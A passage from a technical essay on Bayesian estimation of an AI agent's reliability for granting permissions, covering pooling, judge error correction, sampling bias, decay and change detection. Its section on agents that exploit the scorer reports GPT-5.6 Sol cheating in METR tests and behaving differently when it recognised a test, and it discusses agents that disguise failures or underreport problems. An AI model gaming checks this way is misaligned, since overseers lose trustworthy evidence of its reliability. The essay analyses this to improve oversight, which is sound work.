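| Refunds, 2 of 3 | 0.87 | 0.60; 0.25 | 0.87; 0.74 | 0.94; 0.91 |

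If emails resemble the other categories, partial pooling saves some reviewing. The lower bound would reach 0.85 after three more successful emails, compared with ten under the uniform prior. But reaching 0.90 would still take 19 more, compared with 20. A prior centred on 0.90 provides little evidence that an agent is better than 0.90, so pooling helps least with strict standards, which are the most important ones.

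The office agent's four categories alone are too few to estimate d. Calendar edits and chat replies have similar rates, and the other two records are short, so the data are most probable if all four reliabilities are identical. A system that adopted the best-fitting prior would pool the categories fully and estimate the reliability of refunds at 0.94. But the evidence for identical reliabilities is weak, because the record is only about 4.5 times as probable under them as under Beta(18, 2).

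A fully Bayesian model averages over the plausible values of d instead of choosing one, but with few categories the result depends heavily on the prior for d. Bowyer and colleagues use a prior with a mean of 1. With d equal to 1 and a group mean of 0.90, the refund estimate would be about 0.73. Luettgau and colleagues assume much more similarity in their model of reasoning and coding questions. Their prior makes it likely that domains differ by less than 0.1 in log-odds, the logarithm of θ/(1 − θ), which is about one percentage point at a reliability of 0.90. They had thousands of answers, enough to outweigh this prior and keep the estimates for the two domains at 0.84 and 0.47, but three refunds would be too few to outweigh it.

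### Evidence from evaluations

Several evaluations have found partial pooling useful. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a joint exercise by government AI safety bodies, compared statistical models of two agents' results on hacking challenges. A hierarchical Beta-binomial model that grouped tasks by benchmark fitted best, and adding a further level for the domain made the fit slightly worse.

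*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial with five laboratory tasks, considered both independent and partially pooled models. It selected a pooled model by cross-validation, which tests how well a model predicts outcomes that were not used to fit it. An owner could use the same test but should score each category separately. Calendar edits make up 200 of the office agent's 261 outcomes, so a model could predict well overall and still be badly wrong about refunds.

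*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares a hierarchical model with three simpler methods. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical model's estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of outcomes. This stability helps when data are scarce, but it does not guarantee accuracy, because a strong prior makes an estimate stable even when it pulls the estimate towards the wrong value.

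The benefit of sharing evidence also depends on how tasks are grouped. *HSPR* (2026) estimates a software agent's benchmark score from a small share of the tasks, grouping tasks by which earlier agents solved them. On SWE-bench Full, 2,294 tasks form about 276 groups, so each outcome provides evidence about roughly seven other tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 426 groups for 500 tasks, so there is little evidence to share, and the method gained less there. Grouping by past results can work well. On SWE-bench Full, new agents solved only 1.8% of the tasks that no earlier agent in the comparison had solved. But it requires several agents to attempt the same tasks, and an office agent's tasks, such as answering a particular email, rarely repeat.

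### How safe actions can vouch for risky ones

The shared prior raises the refund estimate from 0.60 to 0.87 and the lower bound from 0.25 to 0.74, but all the added evidence comes from other, mostly safer actions. If the agent really gets only 60% of refunds right, the error would be slow to correct. The estimate would stay above 0.75 for about 18 more refunds, on average.

Pooling is justified if the categories are exchangeable. This means that, before seeing any outcomes, the owner has no reason to expect one category to be more reliable than another, so swapping their labels would not change the prior. Their actual reliabilities can still differ. Refunds and meeting changes are probably not exchangeable, because only refunds require the agent to apply a policy and check a payment.

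Categories that share a subject may still not be exchangeable. In the joint exercise, both benchmarks consisted of hacking challenges, but the stronger agent solved about 68% of the tasks on InterCode CTF and about 11% on Cybench. The weaker agent solved about 57% and 8%. The benchmark affected success more than any other variable that Seah and colleagues examined, including the agent. A prior based on the easier benchmark would have been far too high for the harder one.

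One remedy is to pool only within a risk class, so that refunds share evidence with other payments but not with calendar edits. Two equally risky actions may still differ in difficulty, and therefore in reliability, but the restriction ensures that successes on low-risk actions never help to release a high-risk one. However, a category that is alone in its class has no others to pool with, so refunds might go back to the uniform prior and a lower bound of 0.25.

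Another remedy is to cap the weight of the shared prior. If the owner keeps the group mean of 0.90 but limits d to 2, the refund estimate becomes 0.76 and the lower bound 0.42. The group still affects the estimate, but a few real failures would now outweigh it. An owner who wants more protection can calculate the lower bound with and without pooling and use the smaller, so that evidence from other categories can delay a release but never bring it forward.

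### Predicting success from features

A contextual model predicts the success of each action from its features, instead of giving every action in a category the same estimate. For a yes-or-no outcome, the usual choice is logistic regression:

ln(θ / (1 − θ)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each x is a feature, and its β is how much that feature raises or lowers the log-odds of success. For external emails, x₁ might be 1 if the recipient is new, and x₂ might be 1 if there is an attachment. With β₀ = 3, β₁ = −1 and β₂ = −0.8, an email to a known recipient without an attachment has a success probability of 0.95. This falls to 0.88 with a new recipient, 0.90 with an attachment, and 0.77 with both.

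Fixed categories would need four separate records for these combinations, while the regression estimates three numbers from all the emails together. With ten such features, there would be 1,024 combinations, but the regression would estimate only 11 numbers. It can use so few because it assumes that each feature has the same effect on the log-odds whatever the others are. If attachments are dangerous only when the recipient is new, the model needs an extra term for that combination and enough examples to estimate it.

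According to the documentation for bayesianbandits, a developer can keep options independent by giving each its own block of coefficients, or use shared coefficients so that evidence about one option also informs the estimates for others. For yes-or-no outcomes, the library approximates the posterior, because regression models for such outcomes have no exact update as simple as adding one to a Beta parameter. A generalized linear mixed model combines regression with partial pooling. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends such models for benchmarks, partly because they estimate how difficult each test item is.

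Recent work extends the idea to agents and tasks without any record. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) predicts success on coding tasks from an agent's ability and a task's difficulty. It estimates ability from the agent's language model and the software around it, and difficulty from the problem statement, the tests, the reference solution and the state of the code. Much of this information would be missing for an office agent, because its owner has no reference solution for an email that hasn't arrived yet.

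*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) predicts how hard a task is using only information available before an agent runs, such as the task description. Its dataset covers 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks and 497 combinations of model and surrounding software, with an average of 1.2 attempts per agent-task pair. With so few attempts per pair, the data are better suited to showing which tasks are hard for agents in general than how reliably one agent performs one task.

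For permissions, the greatest risk of a contextual model is that it gives an estimate for any action, however unusual. If every recorded refund was below £100, the model can still assign a probability of success to a refund of £5,000, but only by assuming the trend continues far beyond the data. Counts are also easier to audit. An owner can combine the two by releasing each category based on its own counts and using the contextual model only to pick out actions for review, such as emails with a predicted success probability below 0.90. A poor prediction would then waste a reviewer's time or miss a doubtful email, but could not release a category whose own record did not justify it.

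## How outcomes enter the record

The estimates so far assume that every success and failure is recorded correctly. In practice, whatever judges the outcomes can make mistakes, and those mistakes affect the posterior along with the agent's own.

An automated test is easy to run and consistent, but it checks only what its author thought of. It can confirm that a meeting is in the calendar at the right time, but not that the client wanted the meeting. A person can judge whether the client wanted it, but may approve an action without reading it closely. A language model can check every action, but may approve too many. Complaints reflect real consequences, but they arrive late, and many people who receive a bad email never reply. If the system counts silence as success, the newest actions will look better than they are, so it should wait until complaints would usually have arrived before recording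 an outcome.

### How a judge's errors change the success rate

Call whatever decides the outcome the judge. Two numbers describe its accuracy: g, the share of good actions that it passes, and h, the share of bad actions that it passes. Its two error rates are therefore 1 − g and h. Since an action is good with probability θ,

observed rate = g × θ + h × (1 − θ)

Suppose a judge passes 95% of good actions and 30% of bad ones. If half of the agent's actions are good, the judge passes 62.5% of all actions (47.5% + 15%), which overstates the agent's reliability by 12.5 percentage points. More data does not correct this error. After 10,000 outcomes, the lower bound would be about 0.617, so the estimate would almost rule out the true value of 0.5.

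The table compares this judge with one that passes 96% of good actions and 75% of bad ones.

| True θ | Observed rate, g = 0.95 and h = 0.30 | Observed rate, g = 0.96 and h = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 62.5% | 85.5% |
| 0.70 | 75.5% | 89.7% |
| 0.85 | 85.3% | 92.9% |
| 0.95 | 91.8% | 95.0% |
| 1.00 | 95.0% | 96.0% |

Both judges overrate poor agents and underrate very good ones. The first judge could never show that an agent's reliability is above 0.95, because it marks 5% of a perfect agent's actions as failures. The second judge hardly distinguishes between agents. If a firm switched from the first judge to the second, an agent with a true reliability of 0.70 would appear to improve by 14 percentage points.

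Some real judges are as lenient as the second one. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty student programs and then judged one another's feedback. People had labelled the feedback from six of the models, which took about 200 hours. Most of the judges approved more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Overall accuracy hides this weakness because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. At that share, the second judge would be right 91% of the time, while one that approved everything would be right 92.5% of the time.

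Newer models have replaced most of those judges, and errors differ between tasks. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. On 164 human-labelled pairs, it correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones, so it was more likely to miss a match than to report a false one. An owner therefore has to measure the judge's errors on the kind of action it will judge.

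Adding more judges helps less than it might seem to. A simple majority of Jain and colleagues' 14 judges caught only 19% of the invalid feedback, and letting any four judges veto an item raised this to 31%. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.66 to 0.71 between the errors of repeated votes from MiniMax models. Under the design-effect formula, even a very large jury with such correlations provides about as much information as one and a half independent votes.

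### Correcting the rate with a labelled subsample

If the owner knows g and h, solving the formula for θ removes the bias:

θ = (observed rate − h) / (g − h)

For the first judge, this formula gives (0.625 − 0.30) / 0.65 = 0.50. Statisticians call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on correcting estimates from imperfect tests. To estimate g and h, a careful person labels some of the actions the judge has judged.

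The labelled sample adds its own uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval that accounts for both samples. Suppose the judge passes 625 of 1,000 actions and, in a separate labelled sample, 95 of 100 good actions and 30 of 100 bad ones. The 95% interval for θ then runs from about 0.41 to 0.59. Judging an unlimited number of further actions would narrow it only to 0.42 to 0.58, because the uncertainty about g and h would remain. The 1,000 judged actions have an effective sample size of about 120.

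In this example, the owner would do better to ignore the judge. If the 200 labelled actions are a random sample from the category, their own success rate has a margin of only 0.07 on either side. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their correction beats human labels alone only for some combinations of θ, g and h. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes an alternative called PPI++, which starts from the human labels and uses the judge to adjust them:

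estimate = labelled success rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on the other actions − judge's pass rate on the labelled actions)

The owner chooses λ to minimise the variance. With the same 1,200 actions, the margin falls to about 0.055.

The Rogan–Gladen correction is more useful when one labelled sample has to serve for several months or categories. It still works if the share of good actions changes, provided g and h stay the same. This assumption can fail because a judge that is accurate about chat replies may miss a wrong refund if it has no access to the payment record. The correction also becomes unstable when g and h are close. For the more lenient judge in the table, the difference is 0.21, so dividing by it makes any error in the observed rate almost five times as large.

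The best labelled sample for a reliable agent consists mostly of good actions. If θ is 0.95 and the judge passes 95% of good actions and 30% of bad ones, the variance formula of Lee and colleagues implies a sample with about nine good actions for every bad one. The good actions that the judge wrongly fails then distort the rate more than the bad ones it wrongly passes, because good actions are so much more common.

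### Missing failures in the agent "Bob"

A faulty success signal can also mislead Thompson sampling. Bob is an AI agent that works on software projects in autonomous sessions and has a blog in its own name. Bob (2026), in *When Your Bandit Stops Exploring*, describes a selector that used Thompson sampling to pick one of six kinds of work for each session. A session counted as a success if it produced any code changes or other deliverables. In March 2026, the posteriors showed almost no failures in five of the six categories:

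| Work category | Live posterior | Live mean | Sessions replayed | Mean after replay with graded rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Beta(37.3, 1.0) | 0.97 | 172 | 0.43 |
| Infrastructure | Beta(16.4, 1.0) | 0.94 | 112 | 0.39 |
| Code | Beta(15.7, 1.0) | 0.94 | 231 | 0.33 |
| Strategic work | Beta(9.0, 1.0) | 0.90 | 101 | 0.44 |
| Content | Beta(8.1, 1.0) | 0.89 | 66 | 0.53 |
| Work on other repositories | Beta(4.5, 2.8) | 0.62 | 55 | 0.50 |

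This is one project's account of its own system. The project blames the yes-or-no reward, saying that about 85% of sessions produce something whatever the category. A high success rate does make categories hard to tell apart, but it cannot explain why no failures were recorded. If each category started at Beta(1, 1), as in the project's *Thompson Sampling for Agent Learning*, the five categories had about 81 recorded successes in total. At a success rate of 85%, there should also have been about 14 failures. The chance of 81 successes in a row is 0.85⁸¹, or about two in a million.

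The fractional counts suggest that the system was discounting old outcomes. *The bandit that forgot every reward*, a later post from the same project, describes code that shrank the counts at every update. But discounting shrinks successes and failures alike, so it would not remove only the failures. When the project replayed the yes-or-no rule over 737 past sessions, failures appeared, and most categories had means of 0.86 or higher. Unproductive sessions most likely never reached the live record, although the post doesn't consider this possibility.

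The post's claim that exploration was dead is only partly right. When several posteriors have the form Beta(α, 1), the chance that one of them produces the highest draw is its α divided by the sum of all their αs. The selector would therefore have picked triage about 43% of the time and content about 9%. It would have picked work on other repositories, the only category with recorded failures, about once in 2,900 sessions. Among the other five categories, each success made the selector more likely to pick that category again, so it favoured whichever had been done most.

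### Graded outcomes

The project replaced the yes-or-no reward with a grade between 0 and 1. A productive session with no listed deliverables scores 0.3, one deliverable scores 0.5, two or three score 0.7, and four or more score at least 0.9. The system then subtracts penalties for problems mentioned in the session's journal, such as 0.08 for each blocker (up to 0.25) and 0.12 for an interruption. A session with two deliverables, one blocker and some unfinished work, which also loses 0.08, would score 0.7 − 0.08 − 0.08 = 0.54.

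A Beta posterior can take a grade r as a fractional update:

Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + r, b + 1 − r)

A grade of 0.54 adds 0.54 to the first parameter and 0.46 to the second. On average this gives the same result as the weighted coin toss described earlier, without the extra noise. However, the posterior now estimates the average grade instead of the chance of success. Its 95% bounds are approximate and usually too wide, because grades between 0 and 1 vary less than successes and failures with the same average. For example, twenty sessions that all score 0.5 give Beta(11, 11), which has a standard deviation of 0.10 even though the grades did not vary.

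A success rate is more useful than an average grade for deciding permissions. An average of 0.8 could come from 100 acceptable refunds or from 80 perfect ones and 20 payments to the wrong customer. The owner can avoid this ambiguity by setting a minimum acceptable grade and recording each action as a success if it meets that grade and a failure if it doesn't.

In Bob's replay, the new grades changed the ranking as well as the averages. Work on other repositories rose from last place to second, and code fell to last. According to the post, the new order matches Bob's experience, but that is not an independent check. The replay reused sessions Bob had already chosen, so it doesn't show that the new rewards would lead to better choices. Because the penalties depend on the agent's own journal, an agent could also raise its score by reporting fewer problems.

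The replay also revealed that the session-recording script never passed on the journal's location, so every session appeared to have no deliverables. Every productive session therefore scored 0.3, which in effect made the graded system a yes-or-no system with a lower maximum.

A grade can also be recorded against the wrong item. According to the same project's *Thompson Sampling for Agent Session Management*, a language model grades each session, and the grade updates the record of every stored "lesson" in the agent's prompt, so a useless lesson can look helpful if it mostly appears in easy sessions. The project checks for this by comparing sessions with and without the lesson within the same category of work. The office agent's owner would have a similar problem with a task that involved both an email and a refund, because one verdict on the whole task would not show which action had failed.

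### Actions that never receive a label

When an agent acts alone, its results may go unchecked. Suppose it sends 100 emails, of which 90 are good. Nine recipients of good emails send thanks, and six recipients of bad ones complain. If the system records only the emails that drew a response, the success rate is 9 in 15, or 60%. If it counts silence as success, the rate is 94%. Recording more emails at the same response rates would not bring either figure closer to the true rate of 90%.

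Checking a random sample of emails solves this problem, because whether an email enters the record no longer depends on how good it was. The owner can check some kinds of email more often than others, as long as the system stores the probability of each check. Suppose the owner checks all 20 emails with attachments and finds 14 good, then checks a random eight of the other 80 and finds all eight good. The raw rate is 22 in 28, or 79%. But each of the eight represents ten emails, so the weighted estimate is (14 + 80) / 100, or 94%. The system has still observed only eight outcomes among those 80 emails, so it should not add 80 successes to the Beta posterior.

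Rejected actions cause the opposite problem. Suppose the agent proposes 100 emails, of which 80 are good, and a reviewer stops 15 of the 20 bad ones. Of the 85 emails that go out, 80 are good, so the agent and the reviewer together have a success rate of 94%. If the owner removed the reviewer because of that figure, the success rate would fall to 80%. The system should therefore record an email as a failure if the reviewer rejected it or had to correct it.

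The record contains some errors that no later event will reveal. A complaint may expose the mistake if the reviewer approves a bad email, but a good email that the reviewer rejects never goes out, so that mistake stays in the record. The owner can estimate how often this happens by giving a second reviewer a sample of the rejected emails.

### When earlier outcomes decide what is tried next

A record can be biased even if every label is correct. The smallest case is the one mentioned earlier, in which the agent gets a second task only if it succeeds at the first. With θ = 0.5, three records are possible:

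| Record | Probability | Raw success rate | Posterior mean, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Success, then failure | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Success, then success | 1/4 | 1 | 3/4 |

The expected raw rate is ½ × 0 + ¼ × ½ + ¼ × 1 = 0.375. The bias comes from giving short and long records equal weight. Shin and colleagues prove that the expected number of successes is still θ times the expected number of attempts, here 0.75 successes and 1.5 attempts. An owner with many such categories would get 50% by dividing total successes by total attempts.

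Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that the raw average of every option is biased downward, or at best unbiased, when the selection rule meets two conditions. First, a better record for an option must never make the rule less likely to choose it. Second, when the rule does not choose an option, that option's outcomes must not affect which of the others it chooses. Greedy choice and common forms of Thompson sampling meet both conditions.

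Their simplest example has two options. The rule tries each once and then gives a third attempt to the one with the better result, or to the first if they tie. For true success probabilities θ₁ and θ₂, the biases are

first option: −½ × θ₁(1 − θ₁) × θ₂

second option: −½ × θ₂(1 − θ₂) × (1 − θ₁)

With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, these are −0.036 and −0.008, so the better option has the larger bias.

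Nie and colleagues also simulated Thompson sampling with normally distributed outcomes instead of successes and failures. With two options whose true means were 1.0 and 0.75, the average bias was −0.19 after 24 rounds. One remedy is to take two outcomes from an option each time the rule selects it, using one to guide later choices and the other only for estimation. This removes the bias but leaves half the data out of the estimate, and it raised the mean squared error by 30%. Their method adds random noise to each choice and then finds the means that best fit the outcomes, given the choices made. It removed about four-fifths of the bias and reduced the mean squared error by 10%, but it requires exact knowledge of the selection rule.

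Shin and colleagues consider that paper's title misleading for practitioners because the result applies only to an option and a stopping time fixed in advance. It therefore leaves out the upward bias from choosing an option or a stopping time because of lucky results. For one well-known algorithm that searches for the best option, they prove that the winner's reported average is always biased upward.

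Later corrections give more weight to outcomes that the rule was unlikely to collect. If the rule had a 20% chance of choosing an option, the outcome counts five times. *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) analyses this method and a refinement that starts from a prediction for each round and uses the weighted outcome only to correct the prediction's error. Small probabilities produce very large weights, so a few outcomes can dominate the estimate. In *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (2019), Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues adjust the weights to limit this effect and obtain intervals that are valid in large samples. All these methods need the system to log the probability of each choice. None of them works in the smallest case above, because the probability of a second attempt after a failure is zero.

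A Bayesian posterior needs no such weights. The probability of a record, given θ, is the probability of its outcomes given θ times the probability of the choices given the earlier outcomes. The choice probabilities do not depend directly on θ, so they cancel when the system calculates the posterior. This is why bayesianbandits updates its posteriors for Thompson sampling without reweighting. If true reliabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the categories whose record was a single failure would have an average reliability of exactly 1/3, as the table shows.

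But the posterior mean can still be biased for a particular θ. In the smallest case, it averages 0.479 when θ is 0.5. The argument also holds only if the record contains everything that influenced the choices. If a manager keeps assigning refunds to an agent because of good results that nobody recorded, or if complaints determine which outcomes reach the system, the choices no longer cancel out. A wrong label also changes the posterior just as a correct one would.

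### Agents that exploit the scorer

The correction for a judge's errors assumes that those errors don't depend on what the agent is trying to do. An agent that looks for ways to pass without doing the task breaks this assumption. Suppose it learns to disguise its failures, and the judge then passes 80% of bad actions instead of 30%. If θ is 0.5 and the judge still passes 95% of good actions, the observed rate rises from 62.5% to 87.5%. With the old error rates, the correction would give an estimate of 0.88. The owner needs new labels to discover that h has changed.

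METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software.

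The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts. Counting them as failures, its usual practice, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

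Suppose an agent handles 100 refunds, with 70 honest successes, 10 failures and 20 cases where it marked the request as resolved without paying the customer. Its success rate is 70% if the system counts those 20 as failures, 90% if it counts them as successes, and 88% if it discards them. When the record is used to decide the agent's permissions, they should count as failures, because no competent reviewer would accept them. Discarding them assumes the agent would have done as well on those refunds as on the others, but it may have cheated because they were difficult. Undetected cheating still enters the record as success, so the success rate can overstate reliability even if the system counts all detected cheating as failure.

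An agent may also behave differently when it recognises a test. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment. This doesn't show that the model would be less careful with unsupervised office work, but it is a reason to check. If an agent gets 97% of emails right when it expects a review and 90% when it doesn't, a record built only from reviewed emails will approach 97% as it grows. The owner can find the difference by checking a random sample of the emails that the agent sends alone, without signalling beforehand which ones will be checked. Detecting a gap of that size with 80% probability would take about 190 reviewed emails and 190 sent alone.

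## Forgetting old evidence when the agent changes

Even a correctly labelled outcome describes only the version of the agent that produced it. If the developer replaces the language model, rewrites the prompt or alters a tool, the agent's success probability may change while the old outcomes stay in the record. This can happen without the owner knowing, for example when a provider updates a model without changing its name. The Beta update gives an outcome from last year the same weight as one from this morning, so the posterior keeps narrowing around an average of past versions' success rates.

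### How long a drop stays hidden

Suppose the office agent has 190 successes in 200 calendar edits when a new model cuts its reliability at them from 0.95 to 0.70. After m more edits, its posterior mean will be about

(191 + 0.7m) / (202 + m)

This reaches the owner's standard of 0.90 after 46 edits, about 14 of which go wrong. It reaches 0.80 after 294 edits and 0.75 after 790.

The lower bound starts closer to the standard, at 0.92, so it drops below 0.90 after only about 13 edits. But after 100 edits it is still 0.83, which means the posterior gives 95% probability to a reliability above that value, although the true reliability is 0.70.

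The delay grows with the length of the old record. With 1,900 successes in 2,000 edits, the mean would take 496 more edits to fall to 0.90, so the categories with the most evidence are the slowest to show a decline.

### Decay, windows and resets

Several methods limit the influence of old outcomes. In each, the posterior is Beta(a + S, b + F), where a and b come from the prior and S and F are adjusted counts of successes and failures.

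Exponential decay shrinks both counts a little before adding each new outcome, x, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

S becomes γS + x, and F becomes γF + (1 − x)

The decay factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and an outcome followed by k others has weight γ^k. A sliding window instead counts the latest τ outcomes in full and ignores the rest. A reset sets S and F to zero at each new version of the agent. A partial reset multiplies both by a fraction, such as 0.1, so a small part of the old evidence becomes the new version's prior.

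The table applies decay and windows to the drop in calendar edits, using expected counts and assuming the ten earlier failures were evenly spread.

| Method | Edits until the mean reaches 0.90 | Edits until the mean reaches 0.75 | Highest possible lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 46 | 790 | No limit below 1 |
| Decay, γ = 0.99 | 16 | 140 | 0.97 |
| Window of 100 | 17 | 78 | 0.97 |
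| Decay, γ = 0.95 | 1 | 24 | 0.87 |
| Window of 20 | 1 | 14 | 0.87 |

The faster reactions in the last two rows come with more false alarms. If the agent had not changed, the estimated mean would still fall below 0.90 about 26% of the time with a window of 20, because two failures are enough, and about 3% of the time with a window of 100.

Small differences in code can also distort the result. One bandit implementation on docs.rs, a documentation site for software libraries, multiplies both Beta parameters by a decay factor, prior included, and then resets any parameter below 1 to 1. Starting from Beta(1, 1), 50 successes and one failure give Beta(51, 2). Seven decays at 0.9 turn this into Beta(24.4, 1), which retains the equivalent of 23 successes but no trace of the failure. For a reliable agent, this rule erases failures before successes. Decaying only S and F and leaving the prior fixed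 avoids the problem.

### Thompson sampling with a short memory

Forgetting also makes Thompson sampling retry options it has stopped choosing, because an option's posterior widens as its old evidence is discounted. In *Taming Non-stationary Bandits*, Raj and Kalyani (2017) decay every option's counts at every step, including those of options that were not chosen. The mean of an unused option stays almost constant while its variance grows.

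Forgetting old evidence would help the coder from the Strategos example, which Thompson sampling would pick for analysis about once in 26,000 tasks. With γ = 0.99 and a decay after every analysis task, the coder's record would fade enough within 200 tasks for the selector to pick it about once in 100 tasks. If someone had fixed the coder's weakness, the system would then have a realistic chance of detecting the improvement.

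When Raj and Kalyani compared their method with other algorithms on four options, they used decay factors between 0.40 and 0.75. At those settings, the total weight of outcomes across all four options never exceeds four. A memory this short can work for choosing among options, because a poor choice does little harm and the next outcomes correct it, but it would be useless for granting permission.

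Fiandri, Metelli and Trovò (2024), in *Sliding-Window Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Settings*, bound how often the windowed version picks an inferior option. One part of the bound counts the rounds in which recent changes make the window misleading, because another option's highest success probability within the window was at least as high as the best option's lowest. A longer window increases this part. The other part is proportional to ln τ / τ, which falls as the window length τ grows, because estimates from more outcomes contain less noise. The best window length therefore depends on how often the options change, which the owner rarely knows in advance.

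### Whether unused categories should decay

Decay can run on each category's own outcomes or on a clock that all categories share. With a shared clock, *Discounted Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2023) defines the discounted number of plays of option i after t rounds as

N = sum of γ^(t − j) over the rounds j in which the rule chose option i

In the long run, an option chosen a fraction q of the time has an average discounted count of about q / (1 − γ). Refunds are 3 of the office agent's 261 actions, so with γ = 0.99 on a shared clock, their count would average about 1.1 however long the agent worked. Emails would average about 3.1, and even a perfect record with that count has a lower bound of only 0.48.

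The agent Bob had this problem when choosing which combination of model and software should run each session. *The bandit that forgot every reward* reports that one combination had been selected 261 times, but its posterior was Beta(1.26, 1.15), almost the same as its prior. The code multiplied every combination's evidence by 0.99 at each of 4,290 updates. The post attributes the loss to the roughly 16 other updates between selections, but those would remove only 15% of the evidence. At its average rate of selection, the combination should have kept about six outcomes' worth of evidence, so it had probably gone a few hundred updates without being selected. A second combination, selected 265 times, still had 18 outcomes' worth, presumably because more of its selections were recent.

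Bob's project changed the code to decay only the combination it was updating, reasoning that an unselected option provides no information. Raj and Kalyani also decay unselected options, because an option may change while nobody is using it. Their reasoning fits an AI agent better, since a new model can affect how the agent handles refunds even if it hasn't issued one for months. If refund evidence decays only when a new refund arrives, a perfect record from last year keeps its full weight until then. But if every action decays the evidence for all categories, refund evidence decays faster when the agent is busier with other work, even though that workload has little to do with how fast its reliability at refunds changes.

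Calendar time is often a better basis for decay. bayesianbandits' *Choosing and Tuning a Decay Rate* recommends calling the decay function on a schedule that matches how fast the environment changes, for example once a night with a factor of 0.95. At that rate, an outcome's weight falls to about a third after 20 days. A category with 50 outcomes a day would reach a weighted count of about 1,000, while one with a single outcome a week would reach about three.

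### Detecting a change

Decay and windows discard evidence even when nothing has changed. A change detector keeps the whole record until it detects a likely change, then starts a new one. A common one is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which resembles Wald's sequential test but runs indefinitely.

To detect a fall in an agent's success rate from 0.95 to 0.70, the system keeps a score that starts at 1. Each success multiplies the score by 0.70 / 0.95, or about 0.74, and each failure multiplies it by 0.30 / 0.05, or 6. If the score drops below 1, the system resets it to 1, so a long run of successes cannot offset later failures. The system raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold.

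With a threshold of 1,000, four failures in a row set off the alarm, as do six failures in 18 edits. False alarms are at least 1,000 edits apart on average, and a real fall to 0.70 takes about 21 edits to detect. A threshold of 100 would reduce the delay to 14 edits but guarantee an average of only 100 edits between false alarms, while a threshold of 10,000 would raise the delay to 28. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds about seven edits to the delay.

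These delays apply only to the drop the owner specified. If reliability fell to 0.85 instead, the score would barely rise on average, and the alarm would take about 100 edits to go off.

The owner may not know the agent's earlier reliability either. Liu, Lee and Shroff (2017), in *A Change-Detection based Framework for Piecewise-stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, estimate it from the first M outcomes as a rate u. To detect a fall, their version then updates a score g after each outcome:

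g becomes the larger of 0 and g + u − x − ε

Here ε is an allowance for small fluctuations, and the alarm sounds when g reaches a threshold h. A second score detects improvements. If u is within ε of the true rate, the average delay is at most (h + 1) / (d − ε), where d is the distance between u and the new rate. As h increases, the delay bound grows linearly and the bound on false alarms shrinks exponentially.

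The condition on u means that the detector also needs a minimum sample. With M = 20, an agent whose reliability is 0.95 has a 36% chance of a perfect record, which would set u to 1. If ε is 0.05, the score then does not tend to fall while the agent is unchanged, and false alarms become common.

Liu and colleagues combined their detector with an upper-confidence-bound rule and tested it on records of clicks on Yahoo news articles. With five articles, its total regret grew roughly as time to the power 0.69, while the regret of versions with decay and sliding windows grew in proportion to time. The researchers tuned every method using information about the number of changes, which an agent's owner would not have. They also had to choose options at random some of the time, because the detector cannot pick up a change in an option that nobody tries. The same problem arises when an agent works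 unsupervised, because the detector needs someone to check a sample of the agent's actions.

An average delay can also hide some very long ones. In *Sequential Change Detection for Learning in Piecewise Stationary Bandit Environments*, Huang and Veeravalli (2025) therefore judge detectors by the delay they exceed only with a chosen small probability. They propose two tests for cases where the rates before and after the change are both unknown.

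### How decay conflicts with a minimum sample

With decay, n outcomes have a total weight of

1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(n − 1) = (1 − γ^n) / (1 − γ)

The total weight of past outcomes never exceeds 1 / (1 − γ), so the posterior treats even an endless record as 20 outcomes if γ is 0.95, or 100 if it is 0.99. This is too cautious if θ is constant, because the weighted success rate at γ = 0.95 then has the same variance as an ordinary average of 39 outcomes. The posterior still counts only 20, and the lower bound is based on that count.

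With a discount factor of γ = 0.95 and a uniform prior, the posterior approaches Beta(21, 1) as successes continue without a failure. Its lower bound, the 5th percentile, approaches 0.05^(1/21), or about 0.87. An owner who required a lower bound of 0.95 would therefore never release the category.

| Decay factor γ | Limit on the effective sample size | Highest possible lower bound |
|---|---|---|
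| 0.90 | 10 | 0.76 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.87 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 0.94 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.97 |
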